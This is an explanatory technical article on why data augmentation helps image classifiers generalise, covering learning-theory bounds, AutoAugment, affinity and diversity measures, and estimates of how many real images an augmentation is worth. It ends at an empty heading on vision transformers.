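# Why data augmentation improves generalisation beyond adding training examples

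## Data augmentation and what sample-size bounds say about it

Data augmentation is the practice of training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples. Engineers use it mostly for images, but also for speech, text and other kinds of data. The copies take little work to produce, because nobody has to collect or label them, and a model trained on them usually makes fewer mistakes on new data. The larger number of examples explains a good deal of this improvement but not all of it, because two ways of altering the same images can produce the same number of copies and still give models of quite different accuracy.

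Mirroring a photograph labelled "dog", cropping it slightly so that the dog is nearer the edge, or making its colours a little warmer leaves the label correct. A person would hardly call these different pictures, but a computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and each alteration changes nearly all of them. The original photograph is the base example, each altered version is an augmented copy, and the augmentation policy is the rule that fixes which alterations to apply, how strongly and how often.

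Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied all three alterations to 1.2 million labelled photographs. They stored each photograph at 256 by 256 pixels and trained their neural network on random windows of 224 by 224, mirrored or not. With 32 positions in each direction and two reflections, each photograph yields 2,048 copies. They also shifted the colours by a new random amount each time they used a photograph, which alone cut the error rate by more than a percentage point. Without the windows and reflections, their network, which had 60 million adjustable parameters, overfitted badly, doing much worse on other photographs than on those it was trained on. They described the training set as 2,048 times larger but acknowledged that the copies were highly interdependent.

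### What the policy changes in training

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, written w, to make its average loss small. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. With n base examples, each an input x with a label y, ordinary training minimises

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Augmented training replaces each example's loss with an average over random transformations T, which the policy supplies:

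L_aug(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_T[ ℓ(w; T(xᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The sum still runs over n examples, but each one now contributes its average loss over all its altered versions. That average can't be computed exactly when the number of versions is huge or infinite, so the usual substitute is to sample k transformations and average the loss over all n × k copies (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026, *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*). Many training programs draw a new transformation each time an example comes up instead of generating the copies in advance.

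"Amount of data" can mean at least three things: the number of base examples, the number of gradient steps, or the number of distinct inputs. People draw wrong conclusions about augmentation when they confuse them. Suppose a model trains on 50,000 images in batches of 128 and goes through the whole set 100 times. It has 50,000 base examples and takes about 39,000 gradient steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once after one batch. The number of distinct inputs depends on the augmentation. With none, the model sees 50,000 distinct inputs, 100 times each. Static augmentation, which transforms every image once before training, leaves the number at 50,000. Dynamic augmentation, which transforms every image afresh at each use, can raise it to 5 million. The number of gradient steps is the same in all three cases unless the augmented model is also trained for longer, in which case part of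 any gain may come from the extra training.

### The sample-size bound

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on a sample carries over to new cases. In its classical form, the sample size that matters is the number of independent examples. The theory's central quantity is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on the training set and its error on new data. The theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the training and test examples all come from the same source and no example carries information about which others turned up.

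The simplest theorem applies to a finite class H of possible models. Mohri proves it in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a New York University lecture. The proof starts with one model, chosen before seeing the data. The model is either right or wrong on each example, so its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, which is usually close to its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that training error and true error differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

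That is not yet enough, because training picks the model after looking at the data, and it may pick one that merely got lucky on this sample. The remedy is to demand that no model in the class strays. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2|H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. Set this equal to a small tolerated probability of failure δ, solve for ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

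gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The argument does not depend on what the examples look like, so the theorem holds for every data distribution. This generality is the theorem's main strength, but it is also a problem when analysing augmentation.

Suppose ln|H| is 5,000 (about 7,200 bits can index the class), δ is 0.05, and n is 50,000. Then ln(2/δ) is 3.7, and the bound is √(5,003.7 / 100,000), or about 0.22. With probability at least 95%, a model from this class that makes no training errors will err on at most about 22% of new cases.

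If a policy makes 200 copies of every image, treating all 10 million as independent in the formula lowers the bound to √(5,003.7 / 20,000,000), about 0.016. Any policy that makes 200 copies of each image gives the same bound.

### Why the copies do not count as examples

If the 200 copies are exact duplicates, the training set contains nothing new, but the miscounted formula still gives 0.016. *PAC Learning*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, derives Hoeffding's inequality by replacing the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, a step that requires independence. The proof fails there because copies of one dog are far from independent. A model that gets one of them wrong will probably get many of the others wrong too, so the errors do not average out as separate coin tosses would.

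Bounds for dependent data give a rough idea of how much the copies help. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, a 2022 survey, collects bounds based on a graph with a point for each training example and a line between any two that depend on each other. The points are coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour, which makes examples of the same colour mutually independent. The bound then divides the sample size by the number of colours (strictly, a fractional version of that number). If transformations are drawn separately for each image, all 200 copies of one image depend on one another, so the graph needs 200 colours. Dividing ten million by 200 gives 50,000, which returns the bound to 0.22. *Learning from networked examples in a k-partite graph* (2013) notes that a larger sample can loosen such a bound if the dependence grows faster than the sample does.

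The theorem gives a worst-case bound and does not account for variety among the copies, although varied copies may well help more than duplicates. *RoboAug* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, likewise says of its own method that the total number of original and augmented samples is not in general the effective number of independent ones, and that the method's benefit has to be shown by experiment.

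Correcting for dependence doesn't fix the formula's other fault, which is that it doesn't take the augmentation policy into account. Suppose one policy shifts handwritten digits by a pixel or two, and another turns them upside down, so that sixes look like nines but are still labelled "six". Both policies get a bound of 0.016 if the augmented examples are treated as independent, and 0.22 after the correction.

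Augmented copies also break the "identically distributed" half of i.i.d. Test images come from the original distribution, while the copies come from an altered one with more mirrored dogs and odd crops than cameras produce. Even a valid bound for the copies would therefore limit the error on new augmented images, not on the ordinary images people care about. Bouyahia and colleagues note that augmentation both makes the samples dependent and changes their distribution.

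### Networks that fit random labels

Model classes are usually infinite, so theory needs another measure of their richness, or capacity. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points under any labelling, but no set of four points allows this, so their VC dimension is three. As Mohri explains in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, the VC dimension is purely combinatorial, and the resulting bound shrinks as n grows relative to it. The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. Sine curves with a single adjustable frequency, for example, have infinite VC dimension.

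Rademacher complexity measures how well a model class can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. Each input is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the model in the class that agrees best with these labels is scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The complexity is the average score over many rounds of tossing. If the class can fit noise, the complexity is near 1 and the bound is useless. Two augmentation policies supply different inputs, so in principle they could give different complexities. The true labels do not affect the result.

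In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a close version of the coin-tossing experiment on real neural networks. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained as usual. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

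These results seriously weakened capacity-based explanations. Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, training algorithm and images, so any measure that depends only on those gives the same value for two very different generalisation gaps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is about 1, which makes its bound trivial, and argued that VC dimension does not give a useful bound either. They also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to produce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of Inception's. If Inception's parameters are stored as 32-bit numbers, ln|H| is about 37 million and the finite-class bound on the generalisation gap is about 19, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Even the illegitimate 200-fold count of examples would only lower the bound to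 1.35.

The same experiments include an early measurement of augmentation's effect. Random cropping raised Inception's CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%. On ImageNet, augmentation alone raised accuracy from 59.80% to 72.95%, while weight decay alone, a standard penalty on large parameters, raised it to 67.18%. The paper concluded that regularisers like these help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. The claim that augmentation is not sufficient has less support, because all the random-label runs in the paper's tables had augmentation turned off.

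### What the bounds leave open

None of this refuted the theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical results still hold as mathematics, but their conditions are not met. A guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a class of finite capacity, though a model from a richer class may still generalise on particular data. The theorems no longer explain why such a model generalises. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training produces, but Sterkenburg et al. judge that these accounts have no theorem linking that simplicity to generalisation.

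*A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (Zheng, Sang and colleagues, 2019) counts the success of augmentation among the things i.i.d. theories fail to explain. That is fair, but the success doesn't contradict those theories. Augmented copies violate the i.i.d. assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Applied to the base examples alone, it gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap, and a bound of 0.22 is compatible with a gap of 0.14 under one policy and 0.11 under another. However, a distribution-free bound can't explain why accuracy changes when only the policy varies and the base examples, model class, number of copies and number of gradient steps stay fixed, because no quantity in the bound changes with the policy.

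Bounds that take the data into account can do better, and some of them tighten when the data have a known symmetry. The one that Bouyahia and colleagues prove allows for augmentation explicitly. It limits the expected gap, up to a constant, by the sum of three terms:

- √(2·KL), where KL measures how far the augmented distribution lies from the original one;
- √(2·I/n), where I is the information that the trained model retains about the n base examples;
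- an average over the base examples of √(2·J/k), where J is the information that the model retains about the particular k transformations drawn.

In this bound, the number of base examples and the number of transformations appear in separate denominators, so 200 augmented copies no longer count as 200 examples. The bound also depends on the augmentation policy. Stronger transformations can reduce what the model retains about individual images, but they shift the distribution further. In tests on small images of digits and clothing, with slight rotations and shifts, the bound reliably tracked the true generalisation gap. It is coarse in places, though. For example, the KL term is infinite for a policy that turns every colour photograph grey, because that policy never produces the original inputs, yet a model trained that way might still be useful.

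*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) estimates the test error itself for a much simpler model, a network in which only the last layer is trained, using squared error. Earlier theory of such models covered only i.i.d. data. Averaging the loss over a policy's transformations gives the squared error on the average transformed features plus a penalty, with a correction if the policy also alters the labels. The penalty is heaviest in the directions in which the transformations make the features vary most. Two policies applied to the same n images generally have different averages and penalties, and so different predicted errors. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy checked the formula on synthetic Gaussian data, which is very different from photographs.

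## Two hundred augmentations tested on the same training images

A distribution-free bound gives the same figure for every policy applied to the same images, so only experiments can show how much the policies' results differ. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) is usually cited here. It used a computer search to find good policies, then trained identical networks on identical images, some with the policy from the search and others with policies engineers had chosen by hand.

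### How AutoAugment finds a policy

The search starts from a list of 16 image operations, such as rotating, shearing, brightening or inverting the colours. Each operation is given one of ten strengths and one of eleven probabilities of being applied. Two operations in a row make a sub-policy, and five sub-policies make a policy, so there are (16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰ possible policies, or about 2.9 × 10³², far too many to test. Each time an image comes up in training, the program applies one of the policy's sub-policies, chosen at random.

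A second neural network, called the controller, proposes augmentation policies. Each policy is used to train a small classifier from scratch on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images for 120 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The classifier's accuracy on held-out images is the controller's reward, and the controller learns to repeat choices that led to high rewards. Cubuk and colleagues tested about 15,000 policies per dataset, which took some 5,000 hours of GPU time for CIFAR-10. They then combined the best five policies into one with 25 sub-policies.

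The table gives their test error rates for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 network. Cutout is a hand-designed augmentation that blanks out a randomly placed square, and SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Training images | Baseline | Baseline and Cutout | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 4,000 from CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| 1,000 from SVHN | 13.2% | 32.5% | 8.2% |

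On CIFAR-10, the baseline is mirroring and random cropping, and AutoAugment is used in addition to these and Cutout. The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers tuned the training settings for the baseline and kept them for AutoAugment.

The baseline does supply fewer distinct inputs, though. With the usual four pixels of padding, a CIFAR-10 image has 162 possible versions (81 crops, each with or without reflection), and random draws over 200 epochs will produce about 115 of them. Cutout can place its square in so many positions that 200 draws almost never repeat, and AutoAugment's draws almost never repeat either. The larger number of distinct inputs could therefore explain part of the drop from 3.9% to 3.1%, but not the drop from 3.1% to 2.6%, because Cutout and AutoAugment both supply close to 10 million.

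On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Cutout greatly increased the number of distinct inputs but more than doubled the error, probably because a large blank square can hide most of a digit. Good augmentation policies also differ between datasets. Inverting the colours is one of the most common operations in the policies found for SVHN, where a digit's colour matters less than its contrast with the background, but successful CIFAR-10 policies almost never include it.

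The search's own contribution is less clear. When Cubuk and colleagues replaced the learned policy with random ones from the same search space, the average error over 20 runs was 3.1%. They count this as an improvement on the 3.9% baseline, but mirroring, cropping and Cutout reach 3.1% without the extra operations.

Later methods dropped most of the search. RandAugment tunes only two numbers, the number of operations per image and a single strength for all of them. TrivialAugment tunes nothing and applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) lists published accuracies for the Wide-ResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment reaches 97.4%, RandAugment 97.3% and TrivialAugment 97.5%, against 96.1% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, AutoAugment reaches 82.9%, RandAugment 83.3% and TrivialAugment 84.3%.

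TrivialAugment does well even though random policies in the AutoAugment experiment did not. One possible reason is that a random AutoAugment policy fixes a short list of operations and strengths before training starts, whereas TrivialAugment draws new ones for every image. Cubuk and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they added sub-policies, up to about 20.

### Affinity and diversity

AutoAugment shows that policies differ but not what the good ones have in common. To find out, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet in *Affinity and Diversity* (2020). Most were single transformations with a set strength and probability. On CIFAR-10 they trained a Wide-ResNet-28-2 for 78,000 gradient steps and averaged ten runs from different starting parameters. On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 for 112,600 steps, with one run per augmentation.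 For each dataset, every policy used the same base examples, network and number of steps.

The clean baselines, trained without the augmentation under test, reached 89.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.06% on ImageNet. Every ImageNet model, including the baseline, was trained on random crops, so the ImageNet results measure what an augmentation adds to cropping.

Affinity measures how far a policy shifts the data. It needs a model m trained on clean data, a validation set D_val of images held out from training, and a copy D′_val in which the policy has transformed each image once. With A for accuracy,

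affinity = A(m, D′_val) − A(m, D_val).

An affinity of zero means the clean model is as accurate on augmented images as on ordinary ones. An affinity of −15% means its accuracy falls, for example, from 90% to 75%. The policy that turns sixes upside down would have a very low affinity, because the clean model would classify many of them as nines.

Affinity depends on both the model and the data, whereas the KL term in the bound that Bouyahia and colleagues prove depends only on the data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classes of points in a plane. Moving the points parallel to the boundary between the classes increases the KL divergence but does not change affinity, because the model's predictions stay the same. Turning every photograph grey makes the KL term infinite, but the affinity of this augmentation is ordinary and finite.

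Diversity measures how hard the augmented data are to fit. It is the expected training loss at the end of training under the policy:

diversity = E[ L_train(m, D′_train) ],

where D′_train is the augmented training set and m is now a model trained on it. Normally a high training loss is a bad sign, and here too it can be. As Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out, a search that only maximised training loss would end up with policies that erase everything from the images.

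Diversity also differs from the number of versions an augmentation can make of an image. The researchers compared it with entropy, which for equally likely versions is the logarithm of their number. The two agreed well for combinations of mirroring, cropping and Cutout, but less clearly for rotations and shears. Rotating an image 5 degrees to the left or right at random gives as many versions as rotating it 60 degrees to the left or right, but the larger rotation changes the image far more.

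### Why neither measure is enough alone

Many successful policies had affinities far from zero, so good augmentation does not depend on keeping the distribution shift small. Rotating half the images by 45 degrees, applying Cutout with a 16-pixel square, and several combinations of mirroring, cropping and Cutout all had affinities below −15%, yet each raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. Among the augmentations that helped, affinity was a poor guide to how much they helped.

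The clearest example is a rotation of exactly 60 degrees, left or right at random, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues applied with probabilities from 10% to 90%. Affinity falls linearly as the probability p rises because, by definition, a fraction p of the validation images are rotated, so the loss of accuracy is p times the loss on a fully rotated set. Test accuracy rises to a peak at an intermediate probability and then declines, tracking diversity at low probabilities but not at high ones.

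At any of these probabilities, an image has only three versions (upright, turned left and turned right), and nearly all of them appear over such a long training run. The number of distinct inputs is therefore almost the same throughout the series, but accuracy differs by more than a point. The probability instead changes how often the network sees each version.

The two measures together predict accuracy better than either does alone. At a given diversity, augmentations with higher affinity consistently gave higher accuracy, and at a given affinity, higher diversity generally helped. *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* (Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues, 2021), the version published a year later, redefines both measures as ratios to their clean values, so an affinity of −15% becomes about 0.83. It also compares augmentations in pairs. In 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet,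 the augmentation that gave higher accuracy had higher affinity, higher diversity or both.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because a pair fails the check only if the better augmentation is lower on both measures. If affinity and diversity were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, 75% of pairs would still pass. If higher diversity always came with lower affinity, every pair would pass, whatever the accuracies. The check therefore supports the claim that being lower on both measures is bad, but it does not show which of two augmentations will give higher accuracy when one has more affinity and the other more diversity, which is the choice an engineer usually faces.

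Diversity's practical value is also limited because computing it requires a full training run under the policy, after which one could measure the test accuracy directly. In the 2021 version, the loss after ten epochs correlated well with the final loss, so Diversity can be estimated with less compute.

### The static control

In their experiment most relevant to the number of examples, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared dynamic with static augmentation on CIFAR-10. Under static augmentation, the network saw the same number of distinct inputs as in clean training, but from a shifted distribution.

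Almost every static augmentation did worse than clean training. The only exceptions were some versions of cropping, whose gains were smaller than the standard error. Each random augmentation also did worse when static than when dynamic. Training loss was always lower under static augmentation, and it varied little between augmentations.

The control is strong evidence that, in this setting, an augmentation helps only if it increases the number of distinct inputs. The static and dynamic versions apply the same transformations with the same probabilities, but the benefit disappears when each image has a single fixed version. However, some dynamic augmentations gave lower accuracy than the clean baseline even though they supplied many more distinct inputs, so increasing that number is not sufficient. The 60-degree rotations also gave different accuracies with the same number of distinct inputs.

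The setting is narrow (small images, one fairly small network, mostly single transformations), and the static augmentation control doesn't show why augmentation helps. With only one version of each image, the network gets fewer distinct inputs and also never trains on both a dog and its mirror image under the same label. Either difference could explain the gain from ordinary augmentation. Static augmentation also replaces the original images instead of adding to them, so the control doesn't show how useful fixed copies would be alongside the originals.

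### Switching augmentation off

Policies with low affinity train a network on images unlike those it will be tested on. *Data Augmentation Revisited* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proposed using strong augmentation for most of the run, then finishing with only mirroring and cropping. Its theoretical argument starts from a sample-size bound and multiplies the number of examples by the number of copies, which is a mistake because the bound assumes independent examples and copies of the same image are not independent. The paper's main point does not need that step. Training minimises the loss on augmented images, but test accuracy depends on how the network does on ordinary ones.

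They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs with strong augmentation, then for 50 more without it. The table shows the loss on augmented and clean training images before the switch, and the test accuracy before and after the last 50 epochs. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another.

| Strong augmentation | Augmented loss | Clean loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
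|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 1.356 | 0.098 | 78.95% | 80.85% |
| CutMix | 0.785 | 0.014 | 79.75% | 80.46% |
| AutoAugment | 0.245 | 0.0009 | 79.33% | 80.09% |

Mixup has the largest gap between the two losses and gains the most from the switch, as He and colleagues expected. AutoAugment fits the explanation less well. A network trained with it already had a slightly lower loss on clean images than one trained with mirroring and cropping alone (0.0011), yet it gained about as much as one trained with CutMix.

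The extra epochs do not explain the gains. When He and colleagues trained with AutoAugment for 1,000 epochs instead of 400, accuracy fell to 78.16%, but finishing the training without AutoAugment raised it to 80.38%.

Turning off mixup for the final phase of training also helped networks that later learned a different task. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with standard augmentation scored 72.0 out of 100 in mean average precision on object detection. It scored 67.4 when pretrained with mixup throughout, and 73.3 when the final phase of pretraining left mixup out. He and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation had taught the network to ignore location, which a detector needs.

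Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried the same thing with their own augmentations, testing several switching points for each one. Turning every CIFAR-10 image upside down throughout training cut accuracy by almost 50 points, but doing so only for the first third of training raised the final accuracy above the clean baseline. Switching off many other harmful augmentations partway through only restored the clean accuracy, and some of the best augmentations worked slightly better when left on to the end. The ImageNet gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers picked the best switching point by test accuracy.

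Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that mirroring every image, then stopping at the right moment, beat mirroring each image half the time throughout training. Both policies show the network the same two versions of every image, so the number of versions can't explain the difference. They note that mirroring every image is a deterministic policy with low diversity, so the originals are new to the network when the mirroring stops. He and colleagues explain the benefit of switching as a recovery from distribution shift, but that would not by itself account for the advantage over random mirroring.

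### Objections and newer measures

Affinity comes from testing a model on altered images, and the alterations can add artefacts, such as the hard edges of a pasted patch. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) conclude that two common assumptions are unfounded in some cases, namely that such artefacts harm training and that researchers can ignore them when using altered images to analyse a model. They also show that existing tests of shape bias (a preference for shape over texture) and of robustness to partly hidden objects are themselves biased. Affinity may mislead too, because it gives the same score to two policies that each lower a clean model's accuracy by ten points, even if one hides misleading details and the other hides the object itself.

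Affinity is limited by its definition because it measures how well a model trained on clean images performs on transformed ones, and that model may rely on features that a better model would not use. A low score can therefore mean either that the augmentation policy destroys useful information or that it removes a shortcut. Distinguishing the two requires training a model with the policy.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that several later studies found the largest gains where affinity and diversity were both high. Researchers have also looked for better ways to measure diversity. *DivAug* (2021) replaced training loss with the variance of a model's predictions across augmented copies of the same image, and suggested that there may be a best balance between diversity and affinity. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) describes another measure, which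 compares the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between examples before and after augmentation.

Bouyahia and colleagues (2026) propose the group diameter, the farthest that a policy's transformations can move an input, which can be measured without training. They prove that it limits all three terms of their bound, and they favour moderate values because of the trade-off between memorisation and distribution shift. Because the diameter is a maximum, it does not depend on how often the policy applies each transformation. A 60-degree rotation has the same diameter whether the policy applies it to 10% of images or 90%, though the accuracies differ.

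Christensen and colleagues use quantities much like affinity and diversity to steer augmentation while a network trains. Every five epochs their method, Ctrl-A, applies each operation to 1,000 held-out images at a range of strengths and divides the network's accuracy on them by its accuracy on the untouched images. This is the 2021 affinity ratio, but computed with the network being trained instead of one trained on clean images. Ctrl-A caps each operation at the strength where this ratio falls to a threshold. It adjusts the threshold to keep the training loss at about twice the validation loss, strengthening the augmentation when the training loss is below that level and weakening it when the training loss is above.

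In the usual CIFAR-10 test, Ctrl-A and TrivialAugment were about equally accurate when using the same operations, scoring 97.53% and 97.60%, with a margin of error of just under 0.1 points on each. Christensen and colleagues argue that this test hides differences between policies because it adds Cutout to all of them, and Cutout already prevents much of the overfitting. When they shrank the Cutout square and then removed it, TrivialAugment lost accuracy and Ctrl-A barely changed. In a revised test without Cutout, with 500 epochs instead of 200 and some other adjusted settings, Ctrl-A reached 98.20% and TrivialAugment 97.89%.

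The difference is about 30 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. The researchers chose Ctrl-A's target ratio using the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of a smaller network, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favour. In the runs on that smaller network, policies held at the same loss ratio still differed in accuracy. One operation per image generally did better than two or three, if one was enough to reach the target ratio.

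## How many real images an augmentation is worth

One way to measure the benefit of an augmentation is to ask how many extra photographs it can replace, which a gain in percentage points doesn't show. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained some networks with augmentation on small sets of images and others without it on larger sets. They then estimated the number of photographs replaced by comparing the sizes of the sets that gave the same accuracy.

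The comparison needs a pool of photographs much larger than the small set but of the same kind. CIFAR-10 is too small, so the researchers used CINIC-10, which has about 200,000 images in the same format and the same ten classes. They removed exact duplicates and every image that also appears in CIFAR-10, then set aside 10,000 images for testing, which left 193,523 for training.

The main network was a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters. Every run took 60,000 gradient steps with batches of 128 images, or 160 passes through 48,000 images and 40 passes through 192,000. Because the number of steps never changed, longer training can't explain any of the gains. Each run used a new random subset of CINIC-10, and each main experiment had at least five runs.

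### Converting accuracy into images

A network's accuracy rises with the number of training images x, steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Geiping and colleagues described this rise with a power law,

f(x) = a·x^(−c) + b,

and fitted the three constants separately for each augmentation policy. When c is positive, b is the accuracy that the curve approaches as x grows. The constant a is then negative, and a·x^(−c) is the shortfall that remains with x images.

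Let f_ref be the curve without augmentation and f_aug the curve with it. The exchange rate at x base images is

f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x.

An augmentation is worth the number of real images beyond x that an unaugmented network would need to match the accuracy of an augmented network trained on x images.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on x images without augmentation reaches accuracy f_ref(x) = 0.95 − 40/√x. With 40,000 images, its accuracy is 75%. If augmentation raises this to 85%, solving 0.95 − 40/√x = 0.85 gives √x = 400, so the unaugmented network would need 160,000 images to match it. The augmentation is therefore worth 120,000 extra images.

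If augmentation raised the accuracy to 87% instead, the unaugmented network would need 250,000 images, and the exchange rate would be 210,000. Two more points of accuracy nearly double the exchange rate because the reference curve is flattening out. Small errors in measured accuracy can therefore cause large errors in the exchange rate. If augmentation raised the accuracy to 96%, no number of ordinary images would be equivalent to it, because the reference curve never rises above 95%.

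### Why strong policies fade

TrivialAugment combined with mirroring and random crops had the highest peak value of any policy. At 50,000 base images it was worth about 100,000 extra ones, but its value fell fastest as the base set grew. Mirroring alone was worth less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 base images. The 350,000 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest unaugmented training set had 192,000 images.

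The 100,000 figure is also approximate. It comes from the fitted curves, and comparing measured accuracies directly gives a higher value. A network trained on 48,000 base images with the TrivialAugment combination did at least as well as one trained on 192,000 without augmentation, so the augmentation was worth at least 144,000 extra images. When Geiping and colleagues tried other formulas for the curves and other numbers of gradient steps, the broad pattern held but the amounts changed. Wider versions of the network gained more from augmentation than narrow ones.

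Their explanation resembles the trade-off between affinity and diversity, though they call affinity "consistency". TrivialAugment is diverse but not very consistent with real photographs. When photographs are scarce, its variety makes up for its odd colours and distortions. A large collection already has plenty of variety, so the distortions do more harm than good. Mirroring adds only one new version of each image, but it does little harm at any dataset size because a mirrored photograph of a dog looks like any other photograph of a dog.

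The bound that Bouyahia and colleagues prove points the same way, because adding base examples does nothing to reduce its term for distribution shift.

Consistency depends on the data as well as the transformation. Geiping and colleagues repeated the experiment with EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where mirroring can turn a "b" into a "d". With random mirroring, 48,000 characters were about as useful as 7,700 unaltered ones.

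### A fixed number of copies

Dynamic augmentation increases the number of distinct inputs but also makes training more random. To measure the effect of the extra inputs alone, Geiping and colleagues made a fixed number of augmented copies of each base image before training and used only those. The table gives the results for 48,000 base images as multiples of the base set. A value of 2 means the network did as well as one trained on 96,000 images without augmentation.

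| Copies per base image | Mirroring | Mirroring and crops | TrivialAugment, mirroring and crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.93 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 2.94 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 1.84 | 3.72 | 2.86 |
| 16 | 1.85 | 4 or more | 3.71 |
| New copy at each use | 1.88 | 3.79 | 4 or more |

The mirroring column is strong evidence that the number of distinct inputs matters. Each copy has an even chance of being mirrored, so two copies of an image are identical half the time and supply 1.5 different versions on average. Two copies per image were worth 1.55 times the base set. Four copies supply about 1.9 versions on average and were worth 1.79 times the base set. Including each image and its mirror image exactly once gave a multiple of 1.89, so at this size a mirrored copy was worth almost nine-tenths as much as a new photograph.

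Adding an upside-down copy of each image produced a set worth only 1.30 times the base set. These copies were worth about a third as much as mirror-image copies, although both sets had the same number of distinct inputs.

The first row agrees with the static control on CIFAR-10, in which one fixed augmented version of each image almost never beat the original. One fixed copy made with the TrivialAugment combination did as much harm as discarding 30% of the photographs. A second copy more than recovered the loss, and 16 copies gave most of the benefit of drawing new ones throughout training. Most of the gain on ordinary test images therefore seems to come from having several versions of each image, and a modest number is enough.

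### Tests on different kinds of images

Geiping and colleagues also tested the same networks on the CIFAR-10 validation set, which looks much like CINIC-10 but was processed slightly differently. They then tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as noise and blur. The table gives the multiples for 48,000 base images from CINIC-10. "None" means that, according to the fitted curve, no number of ordinary images would match the augmentation.

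| Training images | CINIC-10 test | CIFAR-10 test | Corrupted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, new copy at each use | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Blur, one fixed copy | 0.76 | 1.52 | None |
| TrivialAugment combination, one fixed copy | 0.70 | 0.93 | None |
| TrivialAugment combination, new copy at each use | 4 or more | 7.6 (extrapolated) | None |

On the CIFAR-10 test, training on one fixed TrivialAugment copy of each image was slightly worse than training on the originals at 48,000 images, but better above about 75,000. On corrupted images, a single fixed copy was worth more than almost any number of extra real images. With new copies drawn at each use, the number of real images that the TrivialAugment combination was worth grew without limit as the base set approached about 3,000 images. Above that size, no number of extra real images matched it.

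The runs with one fixed copy are the cleanest evidence that augmentation can do something other than enlarge the training set. A network trained on 48,000 blurred images and one trained on 48,000 ordinary images have the same architecture and the same number of base examples, distinct inputs and gradient steps. Only the distribution of the training images differs. The network trained on blurred images still reached higher accuracy on corrupted images than the reference curve does at any size. If augmentation worked only by supplying more data, enough ordinary data would always match its accuracy.

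The "any size" claim is extrapolated from a curve measured up to 192,000 images and applies only to images like those in CINIC-10. A large collection of photographs that were already noisy or blurred might well match the augmentation. Blur in training also prepares a network for blur in testing, so part of the advantage comes from training on images that resemble the test images.

The choice of test matters for mild augmentations too. Mirroring nearly doubled the effective size of the base set when tested on CINIC-10, but when the test images were corrupted, 48,000 training images with mirroring were about as useful as 30,000 without it. An exchange rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of policy, dataset size and test.

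### Ten times more images for vision transformers

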